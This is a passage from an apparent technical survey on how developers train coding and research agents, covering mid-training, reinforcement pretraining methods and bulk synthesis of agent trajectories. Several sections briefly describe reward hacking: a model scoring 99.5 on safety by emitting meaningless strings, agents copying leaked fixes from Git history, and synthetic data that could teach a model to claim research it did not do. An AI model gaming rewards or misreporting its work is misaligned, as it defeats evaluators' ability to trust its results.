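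Cognition doesn't always rely on RL alone, however. According to its *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), it added mid-training before RL for the first time when training a smaller model. It started from Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which solved only 0.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the finished model solved 20.0%. The increase reflects both stages, so we can't tell how much mid-training contributed. Cognition disputes the ceiling, but it still added mid-training when it started from a weak agent, as we would expect from the cold-start argument.

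Cursor, which makes a code editor, does something similar. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a mix that emphasised code, and that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL. This supports improving the base model before RL, but by training it on code, which needn't include any agentic trajectories.

### Small models and small datasets

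In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a research agent from Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B using only RL, with no imitation stage of their own. One attempt at a research task may require hundreds of web searches, which are slow and cost money, so the team built simulated search environments covering general web search, company filings and scientific literature.

To make a simulated search environment, a research agent explores a collection of documents and writes questions and a way to check the answers. The system then predicts what a model might search for while answering them, downloads the matching web pages once, and stores them locally. This cut the cost of search from $4,548 to $17.52 and the wait for results per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. On the live web, the model's average accuracy across the three domains was 27.5% before training, 38.2% after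 training in simulation, and 35.4% after training on live search.

The finished model averages 49.3 across ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. It outperforms the 30-billion-parameter agent in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which recommends high-quality cold-start data before RL. It also scores 44.6% on BrowseComp, above the 39.9% that AgentFounder reached with agentic mid-training. The two agents used different base models and search tools, so their scores can't isolate the effect of their training methods, but a small model reached this result without its developers adding agentic mid-training.

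The newer Qwen model may already have had some agentic training. The first version of the project, *DR Tulu* (2025), started from the older Qwen3-8B and used SFT before RL. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* reports an average over seven benchmarks of 38.6 for the starting model, 56.0 after SFT and 63.7 after RL, so SFT produced about two thirds of the gain. The developers could skip SFT with the next generation of Qwen, most likely because Alibaba had done more of the agentic training itself, though better RL and cheaper practice may account for some of the change.

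The same question applies to a result from imitation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3.5-27B on only 2,852 trajectories, recorded from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1,535 environments. The paper's system, TerminalHorizon, bases its tasks on professional work. A separate agent attempts each draft task to reveal any part that the setup has made too easy. For example, if a task asks for a function that the environment already contains, the system rebuilds the task so that the agent must write the function. It then extends accepted tasks with new requirements that depend on earlier results. The trajectories average 52.8 turns, compared with averages of about 4 to 16 for the other methods in the comparison.

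Fine-tuning improved scores on all 12 benchmarks. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6% to 55.8%, the pass rate on office automation rose from 5.5% to 17.2%, and mathematics scores rose slightly. The fine-tuning set held at most 0.75 billion tokens, the total if every trajectory filled the context window. Su and colleagues would instead expect a model to struggle when it must learn skills and expert behaviour together from a narrow set of demonstrations.

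But Qwen3.5-27B could already use a terminal before fine-tuning. Although Zou and colleagues call it the base model, it scored 93.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition before they fine-tuned it, which suggests it had already been post-trained. Their comparison also shows how much the starting model matters. The best agent built on the older Qwen3-32B scored 33.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after fine-tuning, lower than Qwen3.5-27B scored before fine-tuning. Another Qwen3-32B agent, trained on 490,500 trajectories, scored 27.4%. These scores are equally consistent with Alibaba having trained Qwen3.5 on agentic tasks early or late.

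TerminalHorizon is also imitation, with imitation's weaknesses. It reports no sign that adding trajectories has stopped helping, but *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) finds that adding long ones doesn't always help. Training on short trajectories made agents give up too soon, while excessively long ones taught them to keep acting when there was nothing left to do. Training on short trajectories and then on a selected half of the long ones produced more reliable agents than training on the full long set.

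### MAI-Thinking-1

The best evidence for leaving agentic tasks to post-training comes from a model whose developers tried to keep other models' outputs out of pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes 30 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.55 trillion of mid-training on human-written material. Recorded agent trajectories are model outputs, so the policy excludes them. Mid-training used only a filtered and reweighted selection of the pretraining data. RL then began from a checkpoint that had not been trained on reasoning traces, and the finished model solves 52.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks.

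Microsoft's main reason is the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It also wants the base model's abilities to come from human knowledge rather than from imitating existing AI. It accepts that imitating another model is faster, but argues that a model trained this way lacks the steerability and robustness that a long RL run needs. Testing this claim properly would require comparing Microsoft's model with one that had the same RL but included synthetic data in its pretraining mix.

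Microsoft handled the cold start by choosing tasks that the model could sometimes solve. The model first made 16 attempts at each task, and Microsoft dropped the task if none of them succeeded or if more than 80% did. The model then made further attempts at the remaining tasks, for a total of 128 each, and Microsoft trained it only on those with a success rate between 10% and 80%. Early runs also capped attempts at 8,000 tokens, so failures used little compute. With enough tasks of varied difficulty, a model can learn to solve easy tasks and then harder ones without copying an expert.

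That requires many tasks. Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, kept the 4.87 million that were suitable and linked to a reported issue, and turned 265,617 of those into working environments. Few developers could repeat this, which limits how far the example applies.

The model did later imitate traces, but only from its own earlier RL runs. When a run crashed or a better base model became available, Microsoft AI fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on successful attempts from those runs and then resumed RL. About a million traces were enough. Microsoft AI warns that much larger sets risk narrowing the model's range of behaviour and leaving it little room to explore once RL resumes. This is a more direct objection to early agentic data than the principle about inheritance. If a million traces can be close to the useful limit, hundreds of billions of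 tokens of trajectories might narrow the model's behaviour before RL begins, although mixing in ordinary text could preserve some variety.

Code makes up 54.6% of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining mix, however, so its agentic training didn't start from a general web model. The code data includes pull requests and commits, the raw material from which *daVinci-Dev* reconstructs its workflows. Microsoft also used synthetic data in post-training, running RL in more than 150 generated tool-use environments with over 130,000 tasks. MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a model can become a strong agent without training on trajectories before post-training. It's unknown whether earlier training on them would have made it a better agent or let it reach the same level with less RL.

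### Displaced data, old formats and borrowed behaviour

With a fixed training budget, every token of agentic data displaces other data. Microsoft AI trained 183 models on 61 mixtures of web text, code and other data, and found that among the best mixtures, better prediction of code came with worse prediction of web text. Small experiments can also mislead about which data to favour. For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft compared a mix rich in science and mathematics with one rich in code, training models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mix was ahead on science text early in training, as expected from smaller models, but the code-heavy mix later overtook it.

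Microsoft suspects that two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which had 11.8% of the weight in one mix and 0.3% in the other, helped small models more than large ones. Trajectories from a limited set of tasks could do the same, in which case small-scale trials would overstate their value in pretraining larger models. However, they may do little harm at a proportion like GLM-4.5's, which is at most about 0.4%.

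Tool formats change faster than base models do. The terminal agents that Zou and colleagues compare use at least five scaffolds, and a developer can't know during pretraining which one a model will run in. Formats are easier to change late in training. MAI-Thinking-1 began RL with a plain-text prompt, and Microsoft moved it to a chat format just by reformatting the traces for the next round of fine-tuning. But this ease also weakens the objection to agentic pretraining, because having learned an old format does little harm if a model can pick up a new one so easily. Much of a coding trajectory also consists of ordinary commands like `grep` and `pytest`, which go out of date slowly.

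Trajectories also carry the habits of the model that produced them. When Zou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a teacher on a sample of 100 tasks, it completed half of them, and 13.2% of its actions were exact repetitions. Filtering removes some bad examples, but a model trained on next-token prediction learns to copy whatever remains. Ortega and colleagues add that if a model's own text goes back into its training data, retraining will confirm its existing biases. Waiting until post-training doesn't by itself avoid dependence on another model, since TerminalHorizon learned from DeepSeek's recordings and Cognition's larger models start from Moonshot's weights. Avoiding that dependence requires a base model built from human data and enough environments for it to learn from its own attempts, both of which Microsoft had.

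## The case for redesigning pretraining around action

The arguments so far start from ordinary pretraining and differ on when to add agentic data. Some researchers think adding agentic data to ordinary pretraining is too small a change. They argue that if a model will mainly be used to take actions, the first and largest stage of its training should prepare it for that, through different data or a different objective.

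Chai observes that developers now care about agents but still choose architectures and training methods using knowledge-heavy text such as FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A design that absorbs facts well may not be the best one for reading a test log and picking the next command. *SWE-PreTrain*, which Chai published on 6 December 2026, therefore drops general text altogether and compares designs by AgenticBPB, a measure of how well a model predicts the contents of tool calls.

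### Nothing but agent sessions

Chai's 1.76 million sessions come from 21 sources. They cover five coding scaffolds, including OpenHands, Claude Code and SWE-agent, plus some general tool use. Chai converted them all to a single format. Each model trains on its data once, in windows of 32,768 tokens. The sessions average about 36,000 tokens, so some don't fit in one window.

A model that starts from random weights has to learn English, Python and tool use from the sessions. It has some chance of learning all three because a coding session includes bug reports, source files and error messages along with the agent's commands.

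For the test, each model worked in an offline copy of the repository with the four OpenHands tools it had seen in training. It had up to 100 turns and one attempt per task. Chai compared two recipes on the same sessions. The baseline is a standard Qwen3 architecture. The other, which Chai calls the swarm recipe, uses a design from Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, a different tokeniser and several changes that Chai had tested beforehand. It did better at all four sizes, three of which appear here:

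| Parameters outside the vocabulary tables | Baseline, tasks solved of 91 | Swarm recipe, tasks solved of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 million | 0 | 3 |
| About 340 million | 15 | 23 |
| About 905 million | 25 | 34 |

A score of 34 out of 91 has a standard error of between four and five tasks, so the gap in the last row could partly be luck, but a lead at every size is harder to attribute to luck. The middle swarm model also came within two tasks of a baseline more than twice its size. Design clearly matters for small agents, but testing Chai's complaint about knowledge-heavy benchmarks would still require comparing a design chosen on FineWeb-Edu with one chosen on agent sessions.

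In one of its three successes, the smallest model fixed a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled data. Merging datasets with a certain option returned the first dataset's own dictionary of attributes instead of a copy, so editing the result also changed the original. The model took 25 tool calls to fix this, first looking at the recent commits and then at the relevant part of `merge.py`. The bug report had already suggested returning a copy, so the model didn't have to work out the remedy, but it still had to find the right line, edit it and use the tool format correctly throughout.

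The 91 tasks are again an easy selection. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 484 can be graded offline. If the largest model solved only its 34 tasks out of those 484, it would score 7%. It would score 37% only if the other 393 tasks were equally easy for it, which is very unlikely given how the 91 were selected.

Contamination is a smaller worry. Chai found none of the benchmark's problem statements or official commits in the training data, and 453 of the 484 tasks had no overlap with any training patch. The overlap in the other 31 may be coincidental, since short fixes often look alike, but 31 is large compared with the 34 solutions.

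Chai's models show that general pretraining isn't necessary for fixing some real bugs. It may still be useful, and I'd be surprised if it weren't for tasks where the bug report doesn't contain the fix. Training a model of the same size on ordinary text first and agent sessions afterwards, with the same total compute, would settle most of the argument.

### What "no teacher" means

Chai describes the models as having no teacher. This is true of the training procedure, in which no larger model grades the small one or supplies probabilities for it to match. But some agent, probably a much stronger one, had to produce the sessions. Together AI's *coderforge preview* reports that the company created one collection of OpenHands sessions by running Qwen3-Coder-480B, a 480-billion-parameter model, on about 51,000 tasks. It recorded 258,000 trajectories, of which 155,000 passed the tests.

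Training on such recordings is a form of distillation. Let $q(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the recorded agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. The small model's expected loss on that action is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(a \mid h)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the recorded agent is, and training can't change it. The second term measures how far the small model's choices are from the recorded agent's, and is zero only when they match. Ordinary distillation reduces the same term but trains the small model on all the teacher's probabilities, while a recording contains only one sampled action at each step.

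Sordoni (2026) uses the phrase in a stricter sense in *FrogNano*. FrogNano is a 4-billion-parameter coding agent post-trained only with RL, on about 1,500 environments with synthetic tasks and without distillation from larger models. It learns from its own attempts, but it also inherits whatever its pretrained base model learned. Chai's models inherit no weights but depend on other agents' recordings.

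This limits what SWE-PreTrain can show about frontier models. Imitation is an inexpensive way to make small agents and compare designs, but it requires stronger agents to record. A developer trying to build the strongest agent has no stronger one to copy, and needs some way for the model to learn from its own actions.

### Rewarding a correct guess

RL offers such a way, but it needs a reward, and a web page has no tests to pass. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, take the reward from the text itself. Their method, RPT, works as follows:

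1. Cut a document at some point and give the model everything before the cut.
2. Have the model write out its reasoning and then guess what comes next. It does this eight times.
3. Give a guess a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compare the eight rewards and update the model as in ordinary RL.

Many tokens are easy to guess without reasoning, so the team first used a small model to find the uncertain positions and trained mostly on those.

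The RPT model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the starting model without reasoning. When the starting model reasoned first, it got only 1.4%, so RPT had to teach it to use reasoning for this unusual task before the reasoning could help. The gain carried over to question answering, where the RPT model scored 58.3% and the starting model 52.7% after a further round of RL on problems with checkable answers.

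The team also continued ordinary next-token training on the same documents as a control. That model's score fell sharply to 10.7%, and RL raised it only to 13.0%. This is a weak baseline, because training on the raw text had evidently damaged a model that could already reason.

The experiment only loosely counts as pretraining. It started from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model, and its corpus was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The main run took 1,000 steps with 256 positions in each, or about 256,000 predictions, while ordinary pretraining makes trillions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to try the method on a standard base model and on general text.

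### Rewarding a useful thought

A reward of 0 or 1 ignores how close a guess was. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, give partial credit. Their model, developed at NVIDIA, writes a thought $c_t$ before the next token $x_t$, and the reward is the amount by which the thought improves the prediction:

$$r(c_t) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid c_t, x_{<t})}{p_{\text{copy}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

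The denominator comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. If the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises this to 0.4, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the thought lowers it to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces next-token loss.

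The copy has to lag behind the model by the right amount. A frozen copy would become too easy to beat as training went on, while a copy with no lag would push the difference towards zero and encourage reward hacking. RLP applies updates only to the tokens of the thought and has no ordinary next-token loss.

This takes a lot of compute. The standard setting uses 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so the model may write up to 32,768 tokens to learn from a single token of text. The team therefore trained on one random token per document. Shorter thoughts take less compute, but with a limit of 64 tokens, the model scored far worse than before training.

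The extra computation seemed worth it, at least on a small model. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science after RLP on 170 million tokens, and 38.0% after ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, which took the same compute. RLP also scored higher than RPT at equal compute, 42.9% to 35.7%, although RPT was designed and tested on a much larger model that could already reason. Unlike RPT, RLP also worked on ordinary web pages.

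In the most striking result, RLP raised a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's average score from 42.8% to 61.3%, using 250 million tokens late in a run of about 20 trillion. After identical post-training, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 (68.1% with RLP and 65.3% without), and the model without RLP was ahead on science questions averaged over four sampled runs. RLP seems to have taught early much of what post-training would have taught anyway, plus a modest amount more, though Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with post-training.

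### Rewarding a better continuation

Both of these methods treat the recorded text as the right answer. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) lets a model learn from other continuations too. Its method, self-improving pretraining, was developed at Meta and splits a document into a prefix and the next 128 tokens. An already trained model then judges several possible continuations: the original, sometimes a rewritten version, and up to 16 written by the model in training. Training makes the best-scoring continuation more likely relative to the worst. The original or the rewrite usually scores best early on, but the model's own continuations do so more often as it improves.

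The judge can score quality, safety or factual accuracy. For accuracy, a continuation earns 1 if it contains no false statement, 0.5 if it may contain one and 0 if it definitely does. The team continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model separately for each goal. Its safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1 and its factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6. In the quality run, the judge preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86.3% of the time. The same judge, with the same prompt, had supplied the rewards, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. But its average on standard question-answering tests, which don't use a judge, also rose, from 47.6 to 50.8.

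Tan and colleagues also trained the model from random weights, which neither RPT nor RLP attempts. The model learned from either its own continuation or the rewrite, whichever the judge preferred. Its continuations beat the original Llama's 32.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for ordinary next-token training over the same number of steps. If the batch size was the same as in the other runs, this training covered only about 0.7 billion tokens of continuations, so it is weak evidence about a full pretraining run. It does show that a model can benefit from judgements of its own writing very early in training.

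The judge was essential. Without it, a model trained on its own continuations scored 99.5 for safety by producing meaningless strings of words and symbols.

The paper's other proposal, thinking mid-training, comes later and has more stages. A larger model first inserts short thoughts into ordinary text, and the model in training learns to predict both the text and the thoughts. In the next stage, which uses RL, the model in training reads a prefix, writes a thought and continues the text. A judge gives a reward of 1 if the continuation matches the original well enough and 0 otherwise. Ordinary RL on mathematics problems follows.

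For Llama-3-8B, the average over five reasoning benchmarks after that last stage was:

| Training before the final RL | Average after the final RL |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 16.5% |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 34.8% |
| Text with inserted thoughts, then RL on continuations | 38.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating the larger model's thoughts. The lead from the early RL shrinks from 11.7 points before the final RL to 3.6 points after it, the same pattern as in RLP.

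The starting model also matters. Qwen3-8B was already much better at reasoning, and training it to imitate the inserted thoughts lowered its mean score on the five benchmarks from 59.0% to 42.9%. RL on continuations brought it back to 59.5%. Although the method more than triples the score of a model with little reasoning training, it may add almost nothing to a model that already reasons well because of extensive training.

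### From text to action

RPT, RLP and both of Tan and colleagues' methods train reasoning over text, not tool use. The model's reasoning doesn't change how a document continues, so bad reasoning affects only one prediction, and the next example starts again from the recorded text. When an agent makes a bad edit, however, the edit stays in the file, and the agent has to find and fix it. Self-improving pretraining is a little closer to agentic work because the model builds on its own output for 128 tokens, but nothing outside the model responds to that output.

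Developers could apply these rewards to agent sessions. With RLP, for example, the model could think before each recorded command and earn a reward when the thought made that command more likely. This would need no working environment and could supply reasons that the recording leaves out. But it would also reward the model for anticipating the recorded agent's mistakes, and the problem of the two boxes would return wherever that agent knew something the model doesn't. Rewarding thoughts that predict the environment's response seems more promising, because working out which test will fail before running it is useful no matter who chose the command.

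Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has proposed a larger change, in which models act and choose their data during pretraining. The cold-start problem is most severe here, because a model with random weights will almost never complete a task, so some imitation would have to come first. Chai's results suggest that this stage could be short by the standards of pretraining. After about 63 billion tokens, a model with under a billion parameters could solve more than a third of a set of easy tasks on the first try, which gives RL enough successes to learn from.

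Choosing data well is a separate problem. FrogNano does a version of this in post-training by continually creating tasks at the limit of what the current model can learn, and Sordoni reports that this matters for performance. That limit is harder to identify in ordinary text. Selecting text that the model predicts badly would turn up difficult proofs, but also random passwords and serial numbers, from which the model could learn nothing.

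## How agentic training data is made in bulk

Developers who train on agentic data before post-training need billions of tokens of it, but very little exists ready-made. The most direct way to get more is to run a capable agent on millions of tasks and record everything it does. Some developers do this, but others get most of their data by cheaper methods.

### What a real run costs

AgentFounder was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The coding runs recorded for *daVinci-Dev* average about 42,000 tokens, so reaching that total would take about 7 million runs of that length.

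Computing time alone doesn't rule out recording 7 million runs. In *EnvFactory* (2026), which describes a system that generates tool environments, recording 1,000 multi-turn runs took about 20 GPU-hours with a 30-billion-parameter model as the agent. At that rate, 7 million would take about 140,000 GPU-hours. Desktop agents are slower. A run in *CUA-Universe* (2026) takes about five minutes, and a 128-core server can host 32 at once, so 7 million runs would occupy one server for about two years. A large developer could rent a hundred such servers and finish in about eight days.

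Supplying enough different tasks is harder. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), an RL study, used 259,200 runs and processed 3.47 billion tokens. In each of its 90 training steps, the agent attempted 90 tasks 32 times each, so the runs covered at most 8,100 different tasks. Repeated attempts are useful in RL, which compares them with one another, but they would make a pretraining corpus repetitive.

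Each new task also needs an environment to run in and a way to check the result. *Let It Flow*, the paper on ROME, describes making these by hand as prohibitively expensive, and models that build them use many tokens. *WorkFactory* (2026), which builds tasks based on professional work, reports an average of 11.7 million tokens for each task it tried to build, nearly all of them input. Suppose a developer used that many tokens to build each task and then recorded four runs of it, each 42,000 tokens long. Building the tasks would take about 70 tokens for every token of training text, or about 21 trillion for a corpus of 300 billion, which is nearly as many as Zhipu used to train GLM-4.5 before post-training. The estimate is high for coding, where a repository often comes with its own tests, and reading a token takes less compute than training on it. Even so, building the tasks could easily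 cost more than recording the runs.

A web-research agent can work on the existing web, but it needs search engines and page-reading services. Su and colleagues found that the fees for these services were prohibitive for producing training data in bulk, and that complete runs were too slow.

The survey *What Makes Good Agentic Data?* divides an example of agentic data into an environment, a task, an interaction and an optional verifier that checks the result. The methods that use fewer resources leave out or invent at least one of these parts.

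### Planning without running the tools

AgentFounder's first method, first-order action synthesis, does not use an environment. Su and colleagues start with text they already have, including web pages, old search results and discarded trajectories. A model rewrites this text as short statements and files each one under the entity it concerns, such as a city or a company. The statements keep details like dates, because an agent is more likely to need to search for a recent figure than for a fact like the capital of France.

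The example uses three statements about Paris. The Louvre had 8.7 million visitors in 2024, the year of the Paris Olympics. In 2023, a bedbug outbreak led the transport minister to summon transit operators. At the 2025 Paris Air Show, several buyers ordered aircraft from Airbus, including Riyadh Air, which ordered 25 with options for 25 more.

A model uses these to write a question without naming the city or the show. The question is which buyer placed as many firm orders as options at an aerospace event. The only clues to the host city are a museum with a pyramid, a sporting event and a public nuisance. The answer is Riyadh Air.

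A model then analyses the question, writes the first tool call, such as a web search, and stops. Nobody runs the search, so the example contains no result. For variety, the team writes plans for several questions based on the same facts rather than several plans for one question.

Su and colleagues justify stopping after the first step by reporting that good first-step reasoning correlates with completing the task. But a capable agent tends to both plan well at the start and handle later steps well, so training on first steps won't necessarily improve the later ones.

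The plans also need checking, so a judging model receives the facts behind the question and decides whether each plan is likely to lead to them. Half the plans were sound before this check. It rejected 43.5% of all plans, and 82% of those it kept were sound. By these figures, it removed about four fifths of the bad plans and about 7% of the good ones.

A related kind of example covers the end of a research task, when the agent turns its findings into an answer. The model first splits the question into parts and guesses the answers from memory. It then receives the relevant facts and corrects its reasoning, and the team keeps the result if the final answer is right. Su and colleagues use two steps because a model that has the facts from the start tends to recite them mechanically. But in the Paris example, the finished reasoning refers to examining the order announcements, although the model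 called no tool. If the training text leaves out the supplied facts, it could teach a model to report research it hasn't done.

### Adding options to recorded attempts

The other AgentFounder method, higher-order action synthesis, starts with real attempts, including failures that post-training would normally discard. Suppose an agent took 10 steps to answer the Paris question. At each step, a model reads the history so far and writes four alternative actions. The system shuffles these with the real action and lists all five as numbered options. It then adds a statement of which option the agent will choose, followed by the real reply to that action. After the last step, it adds a verdict that the decision was correct or incorrect.

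With $N$ alternatives at each of $K$ steps, the text contains

$$(N+1)\times K$$

possible actions, or 50 in this example. That is five times as many as in the original recording, with no new tool calls. It is still far fewer than the $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, sequences that an agent could produce by choosing among five options 10 times. Forty of the 50 actions also have no reply. The model can learn that the agent had other options, but not whether they would have worked better.

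The chosen option is always the one from the recording, because only that one has a reply. Shuffling the options prevents the model from learning to pick a fixed position. But the model could still learn to choose correctly by recognising the recorded agent's writing style instead of comparing the merits of the actions, especially if a different model wrote the alternatives.

### From a pull request to a workflow

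*daVinci-Dev* takes most of its data from finished work on GitHub. One example comes from Waitress, a web server written in Python. HTTP headers may contain certain unusual characters that Python treats as whitespace, and Waitress was removing them from the ends of header values. A programmer fixed this by deleting one line, `value = value.strip()`, from `src/waitress/task.py`.

The system turns this pull request into training text as follows:

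1. It checks that someone merged the request, that no bot wrote it, and that it changes between one and five Python files and nothing else except documentation. About 6 million of 13 million requests pass.
2. It collects the bug report and the programmer's title and description.
3. It works backwards from the change to find the files that the programmer edited, and inserts their full contents from before the fix.
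4. A Qwen3 model writes a short summary of the request and rewrites unclear commit messages. In this example, the message is an instruction to remove the `strip()` call from the header processing.
5. The system writes the change as a search-and-replace edit, a format that many coding agents use. If there are several commits, their edits appear in order.

The finished text moves from the bug report to the file, a plan and the edit, much as an agent might. But the programmer's title, which says not to strip whitespace from the values, comes before the file. An agent that starts with only the bug report has to find the faulty line and decide how to fix it. A model training on this text has already read a description of the fix when it predicts the edit, so it gets more practice at making a repair than at working out what the repair should be.

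The Python requests supply 41.9 billion tokens. About 4 million requests from the 10,000 most popular repositories, in any programming language, supply another 26.7 billion, for a total of 68.6 billion. The second set also includes programmers' comments and reviews, which provide some real feedback, since a reviewer may object to a change before the programmer revises it. Neither set records an agent running a test and seeing it fail. Many pull requests remain unused, since the developers estimate that public repositories contain about 300 million.

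### Running the agent anyway

*daVinci-Dev* also recorded real runs to supply the missing test results. Each task had a container with the repository as it stood before the fix and the tests needed to check a repair. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 made up to four attempts at each task in the SWE-agent scaffold. Dropping runs longer than 128,000 tokens left 3.1 billion tokens, which made up about 4% of the combined corpus, and the rest came from rebuilt pull requests.

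*IQuest-Q1* took this approach much further. It reports using selected trajectories as models of realistic behaviour, drawing on pretraining documents to widen the range of tasks, and building more than a million container-based instances from code repositories. It then ran an agent on each instance and kept the valid, complete trajectories. If every instance gave one run as long as *daVinci-Dev*'s, the total would be over 40 billion tokens, approaching the size of a corpus built from pull requests, with real replies throughout.

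A real environment can still produce misleading data. If a repository's Git history includes later commits, an agent can look up the official fix instead of working out its own. The recording would still end in success, and a model trained on it would learn to search for leaked answers. In post-training, IQuest's developers remove the later history, block attempts to download existing solutions, and search the trajectories for cheating. They also require the tests to pass with a reference solution and fail when the agent does nothing. *IQuest-Q1* doesn't describe these checks for the million mid-training instances, where leaks would be just as harmful.

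### Instructions instead of recordings

A skill is a set of written instructions for an AI agent, often with scripts, templates and reference documents. An agent normally reads a skill when a task requires it. Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, use skills as mid-training data, which requires no agent runs. They collected 38,040 packages from ClawHub, a public skill repository, containing a total of 218,277 files and about 348 million tokens.

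One package explains how to design an A/B test, which compares two versions of something such as a web page. It lists what the agent should find out first, gives a template for the hypothesis, and refers to a separate guide on sample sizes. Sun and colleagues insert that guide directly after the line that mentions it, so the instruction and its details appear together in the model's input.

A trajectory records one attempt at a task, so a model has to learn which parts apply to other tasks. A skill describes the general procedure and when to use it. At equal token counts, training on skills improved small models' scores on tool-use benchmarks more than training on a set of agent trajectories did. But skills contain no tool outputs, and an author can publish one that doesn't work.

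The supply of skills is growing fast but is still small. The npm software registry listed about 170,000 skills in February 2026 and 1.64 million in June. At ClawHub's average of about 9,100 tokens per package, the June total would be about 15 billion tokens. Many of the skills would probably be unsuitable, since Sun and colleagues accepted only packages from vetted publishers and still had to remove duplicates and automatically generated text.

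### Invented tool use

*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a corpus for general tool use, such as calling a company's booking or payment system. The corpus contains 20.3 billion tokens, including 10.8 billion from technical web pages, PDFs and code.

Another 7.7 billion tokens are questions and tool-use conversations that a Qwen3 model wrote from those documents. One document is a guide to setting up OpenVPN, a program for encrypted network connections, on a 2010 version of Ubuntu. The model used it to write a question about which setting sends all traffic through the server. It also wrote a conversation in which an agent installs the software and creates the security certificates.

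Nobody runs these commands, so the model first checks whether the document contains enough information to infer the tools' output. Guides mostly describe what happens when everything works, so conversations based on them will tend to show commands succeeding. On a current machine, the same commands might fail, and the agent would have to find out why.

The last 1.8 billion tokens are what Jiang and colleagues call native agentic trajectories. The process mostly starts from definitions of real tools, including their names and arguments. GPT-5 and its successors invent users and tasks, then write the conversations, apparently including the tools' replies. Automatic checks reject conversations with missing arguments or replies that don't fit the call. Jiang and colleagues also add runs from synthetic environments and agent traces from an NVIDIA dataset.

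In one native trajectory, an agent investigates an online shop where an order never finishes processing. In the version that Jiang and colleagues shortened for publication, the agent fills in numbered fields and clicks item 8 on the checkout page without first listing the items there. Either they cut that step, or the model that wrote the conversation chose the numbers without a list, which an agent on a real website couldn't do.

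The native trajectories are also short, averaging 2.4 tool calls, so they give a model little practice at long tasks. Jiang and colleagues would like to test a full-size corpus made only of native trajectories, but leave this for later because it would need working environments for tens of billions of tokens.

### How realistic the replies are

The methods produce very different replies from tools:

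| Training data | Tokens | Main expense | Replies from tools | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a plan and first call | Part of AgentFounder's 300 billion | Writing and checking by models | None | None, apart from bad plans that the filter misses |
| Recorded attempts with added options | Part of the same 300 billion | Writing the alternatives | Real for the chosen action, none for the others | Kept, with a verdict at the end |
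| Rebuilt pull requests | 68.6 billion | Collecting the requests and writing summaries | Real files, but no test runs | Only mistakes that a later commit corrects |
| Recorded coding runs | 3.1 billion | Containers and a capable agent | Real | Three quarters of the runs |
| Runs in IQuest's million instances | Not published | Containers and agent runs on a large scale | Real | Unclear |
| Skill packages | 0.35 billion | Collecting and cleaning | None | At most, written warnings |
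| Conversations and questions from documents | 7.7 billion | Writing by a model | Inferred from the document | Few, since guides describe success |
| Native tool-use trajectories | 1.8 billion | Writing by stronger models | Apparently invented, with some from environments | Mostly requests with missing information |

A tool's reply can be useful for training even if it doesn't come from a real system. *SynthTools* (2025) records an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B using synthetic tools and trains small models on the recordings. As with real tools, the agent has to act before it knows the reply. How well the recordings prepare a model for real tools depends on how closely the synthetic tools resemble real ones.

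When one model writes the whole conversation, it can choose each action based on the reply it plans to write next. This recreates the problem of the two boxes. Rebuilt pull requests have the same problem, even though their files are genuine.

Invented replies matter even more when training uses no loss mask, because the model then learns to predict them. An invented test log teaches it another model's guess about how software behaves, rather than the actual behavior it would learn from a real log. A developer could avoid this by masking only the invented replies.

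### Learning from failed attempts

*daVinci-Dev* keeps the failed runs, three quarters of the total, because they show realistic debugging, with error messages and attempts to respond to them. Including them also keeps harder tasks in the data. *WorkFactory*, by contrast, leaves a task out of its SFT data if none of the teacher's attempts wins a comparison of the finished work, so the data favours tasks the teacher already does well.

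The risk is that the model learns to make the same mistakes. Write $y=1$ for a run that will succeed and $y=0$ for one that will fail. If the text doesn't reveal the outcome in advance, next-token training fits a mixture of the two:

$$p(a\mid h)=P(y{=}1\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,y{=}1)+P(y{=}0\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,y{=}0)$$

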